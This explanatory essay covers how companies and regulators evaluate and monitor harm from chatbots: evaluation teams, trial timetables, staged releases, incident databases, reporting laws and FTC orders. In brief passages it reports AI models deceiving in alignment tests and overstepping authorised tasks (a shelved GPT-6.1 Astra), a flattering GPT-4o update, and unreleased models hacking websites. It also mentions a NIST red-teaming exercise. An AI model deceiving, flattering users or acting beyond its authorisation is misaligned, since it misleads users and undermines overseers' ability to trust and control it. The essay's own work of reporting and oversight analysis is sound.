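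Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all develop models and run chatbots, so they are responsible for two of the layers. The division is harder to apply when one company develops the model and another runs the product. For example, a start-up with five employees might sell a grief-counselling app built on another company's model. The start-up can see that some customers talk to the app every night, but it has no psychologist and cannot retrain the model. The supplier can retrain the model but may never learn that those customers exist. The two could agree that the start-up will report signs of serious harm and the supplier will investigate, but the start-up would still need someone who can recognise them.

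Someone also has to decide what counts as "safe enough". Weidinger and colleagues argue that such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair deliberation that includes the people the system may affect. A company's internal council can include experts, but it leaves out the people who will use the product, such as a teenager or a widow.

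### The team and its reporting lines

A four-week study of emotional dependence on a chatbot would need at least these skills:

| Skill | Work in the study | Who receives the work |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental psychology | Choose the comparison group, the tasks and the questionnaires | The ethics committee, which reviews the plan |
| Engineering | Keep the model version fixed and store conversations securely | The statistician, who gets the data without names |
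| Clinical knowledge | Decide when a participant needs help, and respond in a crisis | The study's leader, who can withdraw a participant or stop the trial |
| Statistics | Calculate how many people the study needs, and compare the groups | The council that decides on the release |
| Policy knowledge | Propose in advance which results would require a change | The same council, and the staff who write the model's rules |

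One person may have several of these skills, but a team that lacks one of them will probably make mistakes it can't see. For example, a team without a psychologist may measure only whether people liked the chatbot, and a team without an engineer may not notice that the model changed in the second week.

Job advertisements give some idea of how Google DeepMind connects such staff to its decisions. The *Emerging Impacts Manager*, described in an undated advertisement, assesses models' safety performance and real-world impact and shares the analysis with the Responsibility and Safety Council, among others. The *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* studies risks from new abilities, including persuasion and personalisation, and turns the findings into guidelines for developing and deploying models.

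The council may miss important findings if evaluators report only to the product manager. Suppose a trial finds no average effect on loneliness but more dependence among the heaviest users. The council may hear only that the chatbot had no average effect. Evaluators can avoid this by sending the full analysis to the council and the product team at the same time. They should also agree with the council before the trial on how large an effect would delay the launch, because people will find it much harder to set a fair threshold once they know the result and the launch date.

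### Google moves its responsibility team

In August 2026, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had seen the internal announcement email, reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit of about 90 people into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to a summary of her article in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit* (2026), the unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. The move therefore directly affects human-interaction evaluation at one of the largest AI companies.

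Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but the company turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the transfer to early September and also reported concerns that the team would be less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

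In 2024, Google gave the opposite reason for moving Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the teams would move "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". That supports the staff's worry about access, although Google had also just moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team. The 2026 transfer also had a precedent. In 2022, a review team called RESIN moved into the compliance unit of global affairs, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a news article from early 2024. Google described that change as more centralised governance, while some of the team feared that they would end up protecting Google more than consumers.

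Assurance evaluations are based on the idea that evaluators can benefit from some distance from a model's builders. But a team can be independent of the builders and still report to managers who would prefer not to publish bad news, and a lobbying department has an interest in what legislators read about the company's chatbots. The effects of the transfer will depend partly on whether the team can still test unfinished models and whether it needs its new managers' permission to take findings to the Launch Review forum.

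The transfer also came at a time of commercial pressure. Three weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google faced delayed models, departing researchers and growing pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. People at such a company are unlikely to welcome a test that might cause a further delay, whichever part of the company the testers work in.

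### OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's institute

OpenAI and Anthropic do much of this work in-house. OpenAI's researchers analysed ChatGPT's records, but the company brought in a university for the month-long trial. Anthropic's researchers built Clio, and other Anthropic staff use it to find accounts that break the rules. A researcher who notices a suspicious pattern can therefore report it to colleagues who can act on it. Anthropic's staff ran the analysis even in the 2026 pilot with outside research groups.

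The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and doesn't sell a chatbot, so it has less to lose than a company does from publishing unfavorable findings. Its researchers worked on several of the largest trials with people, including the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, the month-long study of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, and the trial in which most participants followed GPT-4o's personal advice. But those trials used models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect the models' release.

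The institute does get access to some models before release, and it has a partnership with Google DeepMind. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reports on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Those tests examined the model's behavior, which takes far less time than studying its effects on people. To run a month-long trial before a release, the institute would need a near-final model and a company willing to delay the release until the trial finished.

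### The Collingridge dilemma

In the early 1980s, the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects evaluators wherever they work. A new technology is easiest to change before anyone understands its effects, and by the time people do, it is hard to change.

During training, the builders of a companion chatbot can still discourage it from declaring love to users, but evaluators have only short conversations with testers to judge whether such declarations do any harm. A year after launch, usage records may show that some people talk to it for five hours a night. By then the company earns money from those people, and a sudden change in the chatbot's personality could distress them.

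Weidinger and colleagues respond to the dilemma by testing at several points in a model's development. Tests during training can influence the model most, but they work only if researchers have found early measures that predict later harm. The experiments with people have suggested a few such measures, including the number of checkable claims in a persuasive message and how strongly a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship. Later evaluations can measure harm that has already happened, including harm from unexpected combinations of a model and a product. Between these stages, Google used trusted testers and gradual launches, and it ran evaluations for particular countries or languages before entering new markets.

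### A calendar for a four-week trial

A trial in which people use a chatbot for four weeks takes much longer than four weeks. This timetable is an illustration, with fairly optimistic assumptions about each step:

| Step | Weeks needed | Finished by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan and the ethics application | 2 | Week 2 |
| Wait for ethics approval | 4 | Week 6 |
| Run a pilot and revise the plan | 2 | Week 8 |
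| Recruit people and assign them to groups | 2 | Week 10 |
| Participants use the chatbot | 4 | Week 14 |
| Check and analyse the data | 3 | Week 17 |
| Have colleagues review the analysis, then report to the council | 1 | Week 18 |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If a team had started planning a trial of Fable 5 on the day it came out, its participants would have begun on 18 August and finished on 15 September, and the council would have had the results on 13 October. By then, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 was less than four weeks away. Anyone using the results to judge Fable 5.2 would have had to assume that it affected people in much the same way as Fable 5.

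A researcher who wants to compare companies has even more frequent releases to keep up with. The timetable's three-week allowance for analysis is also optimistic, since the biology results of Hong and colleagues took six months to appear.

An evaluation meant to inform a release has much less time, because it can't start until the model is nearly finished. If the builders hand over a candidate three weeks before launch, a four-week trial can't finish in time, even if the ethics committee has already approved it. Launches can slip by months, as Axios reported of Gemini 3.5 Pro in August 2026, but a delay doesn't give evaluators more time if the builders are still changing the model, because there is no final version to test.

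### Shortening the wait

A company can do much of the work before the model exists. It could keep a standing panel of people who have agreed to take part in studies and already answered the initial questionnaires. It could also ask the ethics committee to approve a general plan in advance, so that each new model needs only a short review. If the statisticians have also tested their analysis on data from an earlier trial, the council might get results about six weeks after the model arrives, instead of 18. Six weeks is still longer than many launch schedules allow, but a company could plan for it.

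Panel members gradually become less like ordinary users. Someone who has tried four chatbots for the company may recognise flattery more quickly, and someone who grew fond of an earlier version may resent the new one. The company can limit this by replacing part of the panel each time and randomly assigning members to the old or the new model. It also needs to check on people between studies if a chatbot seems to have harmed them.

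Testing an earlier version saves more time but requires evidence that the new version has similar effects. Two versions of GPT-4o differed considerably in how far they shifted people's opinions, so a shared name is not enough. A better method is to study a range of behaviour instead of a single model, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. A developer can then measure a new model's warmth within days and see where it falls on that range, although the comparison is less reliable if the new model also has a voice or a better memory.

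A staged release lets evaluators start before most people have the product. They might give the new version to a random 1% of users and wait four weeks before expanding the release. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, that is 8 million people, enough to detect fairly rare harms. But these people have not volunteered for a trial, and some of them are ill or very young. If a feature has an obvious danger, the company should begin with adults who have agreed to test it. In either case, the delay is useful only if somebody measures the harm during it and has the authority to halt the release.

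A company also needs rules for when to test again, because a product can change without a new model. The trigger might be a new feature such as long-term memory, a decision to admit teenagers, a large change in the chatbot's warmth, or a rise in the share of conversations that classifiers flag for emotional dependence. Triggers based on statistics need strict thresholds. If an analyst checks one unchanging rate every week, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%. Lowering the chance per check to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but the company will take longer to notice a real change.

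### Whether results change a release

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that companies need to be able to delay or stop a release, or suspend a system already in use. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

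Those tests examined the model's behaviour, not its effects on users. There is no well-documented case of a company cancelling a release because of a trial with human participants. The closest example is probably Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The model's system card describes a small trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Partly because of this result, Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it added them before the release.

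OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after real-world use revealed a problem that its pre-release tests had missed. The company monitored early usage and user feedback for two days after releasing the update to everyone. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add a testing phase for volunteers.

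The company withdrew the update quickly because users could see the flattery in a single reply, and those it annoyed posted examples online. Growing dependence on a chatbot would probably not produce such complaints, because the people affected may be among its most satisfied customers. A company that waits for complaints will therefore rarely detect some harms, even if it finds others within days.

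Usage data more often changes a company's tests and safeguards than its decision to release a model. Weidinger and colleagues report that Google DeepMind paid particular attention to Gemini's answers about medicine, employment and current affairs because monitoring of earlier models suggested that people would ask about those subjects. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards after watching how people used Claude's ability to control a computer. However, outsiders cannot easily tell how often a company saw a worrying result and did nothing. If companies announced before each trial which result would delay a launch, as medical researchers register their primary outcomes, outsiders could compare the result with the decision.

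## Outside access, incident reports and legal duties

Outsiders can check a company's decisions only against the information it releases. When OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, it did not publish its classifier's error rates, and nobody outside the company could supply them. Donated conversations and Anthropic's 2026 pilot have given outside researchers only some of the data that companies can see.

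Even the company that developed a model may not know how people use it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the developer of a model from the host that runs it and the firm that builds an application on it. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, but Microsoft hosts a model developed by Mistral, and Duolingo built an application on OpenAI's GPT-4. Hosts also receive usage data, but their customers expect them not to look at it closely. If people download a model and run it on their own hardware, there may be no central record of how they use it.

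### Proposals for shared monitoring

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect and connect three kinds of information: where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. For a hypothetical therapy app, the model's host would know how much people in each region use it, the app's developer would know what they talk about, and hospitals would know how many people they admit after self-harm. If admissions rose most where use of the app grew fastest, a health ministry would have a reason to investigate. This pattern would not prove that the app caused the harm, because both app use and admissions could rise in a region that had just closed its mental health clinics.

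Under the proposal, governments would prioritise incident reports that they can link to the use of a particular system, and set up ways to obtain other data. They would first request a few specific figures and hire people to analyse them. They would also support technical aids such as identifiers for AI agents, which show who is responsible for an agent's actions.

Stein and colleagues list data that companies could share, along with the drawbacks of each kind. Usage by industry could show that hospitals or courts depend heavily on one model, but competitors could use it to find customers. The number of accounts a company closes for misuse would help measure its safeguards, but a company that has to publish this number has a reason to detect less misuse. Chat logs, shared with users' consent, would support research on overreliance, but users may decline to share them, or behave differently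 if they know they are sharing.

Governments could request this information or legally require companies to provide it. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary arrangements are quicker to change, but the most cooperative companies will supply the most data, so officials may learn least about the companies of greatest concern.

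### The comparison with medicine and aviation

American drug companies must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report them too. The agency combines individual reports with data on the wider population, and can add a warning or remove a drug from sale. In aviation, pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly, so they have a reason to admit mistakes.

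Such schemes have a fairly good record. Stein and colleagues cite reviews that found hospital reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. They also cite evidence that accident investigation sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

The comparison is weaker for chatbots. A pilot knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, and a doctor may connect a rash with a new drug. But if a chatbot convinces someone of a delusion, that person sees nothing to report, and usually no professional is present to notice. Growing dependence on a chatbot also has no specific date, unlike a crash. And the provider may have changed the model by the time anyone investigates.

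Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights took place. For chatbots, the provider holds the equivalent usage figures. It may also hold a complete record of the conversation, which is better evidence than most drug-safety investigators get. An accident board can take the flight recorder from a wreck, but there is no comparable body for AI with a general power to obtain chat logs.

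### What NIST has produced

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to develop public tests that include users. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing for the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In model testing, fixed prompts are used to check what an application can do; in red teaming, people try to make it break its rules; and in field testing, people use it normally.

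Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Testers asked about a television series without wanting spoilers, planned a meal around a diet, or planned a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for riskier ones. Spoilers represented private or dangerous information, the diet represented risks of personalisation such as bias, and false travel information represented confident errors in general. Field testers then rated the application and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

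The full report, NIST (2025), covers 508 conversations that annotators had assessed. It combines their judgements with testers' ratings in an index from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. These are its three example results:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

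The applications had different tasks, so scores in the same column can't be compared. Model testing, which used fixed prompts, made the television guide look safer than field testing did and the meal planner look riskier. The pattern is the same if the testers' ratings are excluded and only the annotators' judgements are counted. But model testing used only three to eight prompts per task, so a few unrepresentative prompts could have produced much of the difference.

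Annotators in the pilot also found conversations hard to judge. In 111 of 741 assessments (15%), they could not decide whether an application had broken its rules. Each test was brief, so the method does not yet measure dependence or other harms that take weeks to develop.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes one of the programme's exercises, held over two days in October 2024, in which around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST did not publish the results, reportedly because of political pressure. Findings can therefore go unpublished even when a government, rather than a company, runs the evaluation.

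NIST also surveyed the problems of monitoring deployed AI systems in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The agency held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The researchers sorted monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and its large-scale effects.

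Human interaction made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that practitioners see a need researchers have not met. Participants wanted to know who was using a system, because the stakes change if the users are children. They also complained that pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy users, and that approval for a field study can take months even when the study is exempt from full ethical review.

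Rao and colleagues also describe why companies share so little. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents, and some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to a security flaw. The report documents these gaps but sets no standard for filling them, so two companies could follow its categories and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

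### What incident databases can count

An incident database collects reports of harm, or near harm, from AI. Rao and colleagues name three: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors check submissions against their criteria. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify cases from that database, while the OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically. Adding up the three totals would therefore count some events more than once.

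Editors of incident databases can check whether a news article exists and whether the event fits their definition, but they usually cannot see the conversation. Each database also defines an incident differently. Participants in NIST's workshops noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic cases and famous companies. News outlets will probably report on a chatbot that persuades a man to attack someone, but probably not on one that gives 10,000 people slightly worse pension advice.

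The number of cases in a database depends on three things:

reported cases = users × share of users harmed × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose a chatbot harms one user in 100,000 every year. In the first year it has 400 million users and harms 4,000 of them, and 0.5% of these cases, or 20, reach the database. In the second year it has 800 million users and harms 8,000. Journalists have become more interested, so 1.5% of cases, or 120, reach the database. The count has risen sixfold although the risk to each user has not changed.

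Dividing the cases by the number of users would correct for the chatbot's growth but not for the change in reporting. These databases are still useful for showing that a kind of harm can happen and for suggesting what to test. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments with small budgets start by collecting such public cases, then consider setting up an ombudsman to take citizens' reports of harm, or requiring reports of major incidents.

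### Which harms the law covers

Several laws require companies to report incidents, or soon will, but most do not cover psychological harm to individual users.

| Rule | Date | Main duty | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly from December 2027 | Monitor use and report serious incidents within 2–15 days | Death, serious harm to health, and some other harms |
| EU rules and code for the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Report serious incidents, within 2–15 days under the code | Similar, with mental health named |
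| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Mainly catastrophic events |
| California SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Adopt a suicide protocol, and report yearly from July 2027 | Suicide and self-harm, with extra rules for minors |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Mainly catastrophic events |
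| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Large-scale risks from frontier models |

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include death, serious damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Jones Walker explains that the reporting deadline ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on severity.

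Articles 72 and 73 were due to apply from August 2026, and the European Commission had published draft guidance and a reporting template, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit decisions, now apply from 2 December 2027. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028. Since both articles cover only high-risk systems, they will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply. Even then, they will cover a tool that scores job applicants but generally not a companion chatbot, because companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

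Since August 2025, separate rules in the Act have required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. The code is the clearest of these rules on psychological harm because it specifies that health includes mental health. But a provider has to report only if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If a user stops logging in after a breakdown and the family never contacts the company, there may be no report.

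California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. The suicide of one person after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify. A hundred such deaths probably would not qualify either, because they would be separate incidents.

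SB 243 deals with those deaths more directly. DLA Piper (2025) described it as the first state law to require specific safety protocols from companies that offer AI companions. Operators must have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover Air Canada's chatbot.

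From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. A low count can reflect poor detection. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts, and both refer everyone they detect. If one detects 900 and the other 500, the second will report fewer referrals and may look safer, although it missed five times as many people. The count would be more informative if companies also had to report how many cases their detection missed in an independent check.

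**New York and Illinois.** The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The Illinois law is similar, but from 2028 it also requires annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit of whether a company follows its plan for preventing catastrophes may not show whether its chatbot makes people lonely.

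Other states have concentrated on children. By June 2026, at least seven had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). Such restrictions may prevent harm, but they do not necessarily produce data that would show whether they have.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children from chatbots. The orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued them under its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

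The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains some of the most detailed questions any regulator has asked about this subject. Companies must describe their assessments before and after release, including the harms they looked for, their measures and thresholds, and whether they used classifiers, human reviewers or complaints. They must also list the safeguards they considered, explain why they rejected any of them, and give the job titles and qualifications of the people who did the work.

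The order also asks for monthly figures, by age group, on how long people use each product. Companies must give the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes per day. Only the heaviest 5% of users exceed the 95th percentile, so it would show very heavy use that an average can hide.

The companies had 45 days to respond. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that data was arriving and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said such studies usually take about five years, and that the agency had chosen only a few firms so that it could publish before the industry changed completely. No report had appeared by early December 2026.

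Even the published report may not show how much or how well each company tested, because under the order, confidential business information will appear only in aggregate or anonymous form. The report could still show what companies generally measure, which would help legislators who now rely mostly on individual cases. Ferguson wants to understand the market before he brings enforcement cases over chatbots.

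A separate FTC investigation has moved faster. The agency opened it in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that in October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Unlike the 2025 orders, these demands can lead to a lawsuit. Much of the concern behind the demands was about unreleased models that had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the documents may contain little about how chatbots affect their users.

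The same month, a federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. The task force was responding to Anthropic's use of government systems, not to harm to chatbot users. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Such lawsuits can force a company to hand over records, but only after the alleged harm, and the records may never become public.

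### The argument over mandatory access

Supporters of mandatory access want outsiders to be able to verify and compare companies' figures. At present, each company chooses which harm to measure, how to define it, which classifier to use and when to publish, and it can stop publishing if the numbers get worse. A regulator could require every large provider to report the same measures at the same intervals. It could also require them to run their classifiers on the same set of conversations, already labelled by experts, which would show how many cases each classifier misses without revealing anything about real users.

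Classifiers can do worse on real traffic, so an independent reviewer would also have to read some conversations. The privacy objection is strongest here, since users did not expect an inspector to see what they wrote. A government with a general right to read chat logs could also abuse that right.

But checking a number takes far fewer conversations than producing it. If inspectors read 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations, they can estimate the share of correct flags to within about four or five percentage points. They could do this on the company's own computers, with names removed, and take away only the totals. Finding the cases that a classifier missed would require a larger sample, as earlier calculations showed, so that part of the check would intrude more on users' privacy.

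Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for OpenAI or Google. A revenue threshold like New York's spares small firms but would also exempt a start-up whose grief-counselling app attracts unusually vulnerable users. The duty could depend on the type of product as well as the size of the company. SB 243, for example, applies specifically to companion chatbots. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, supports transparency but warns that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in the states could produce a patchwork that is hard to comply with and fails to protect children. A common national format for reports would make compliance easier and the results easier to compare.

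The trade secrets objection is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. A breakdown of customers by industry could help a rival, and details of how users evaded a safeguard could help an attacker. A competitor would probably gain less from the error rate of a classifier for suicidal messages. Stein and colleagues point out that when governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. A regulator could keep sensitive details private for a limited time and still publish the rates and methods.

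The case for requiring companies to publish independently checked statistics is therefore stronger than the case for handing over whole collections of conversations. The checks are essential because a company that must publish how much harm it finds can improve its figures by looking less carefully. Inspectors would miss this if they read only the flagged conversations.
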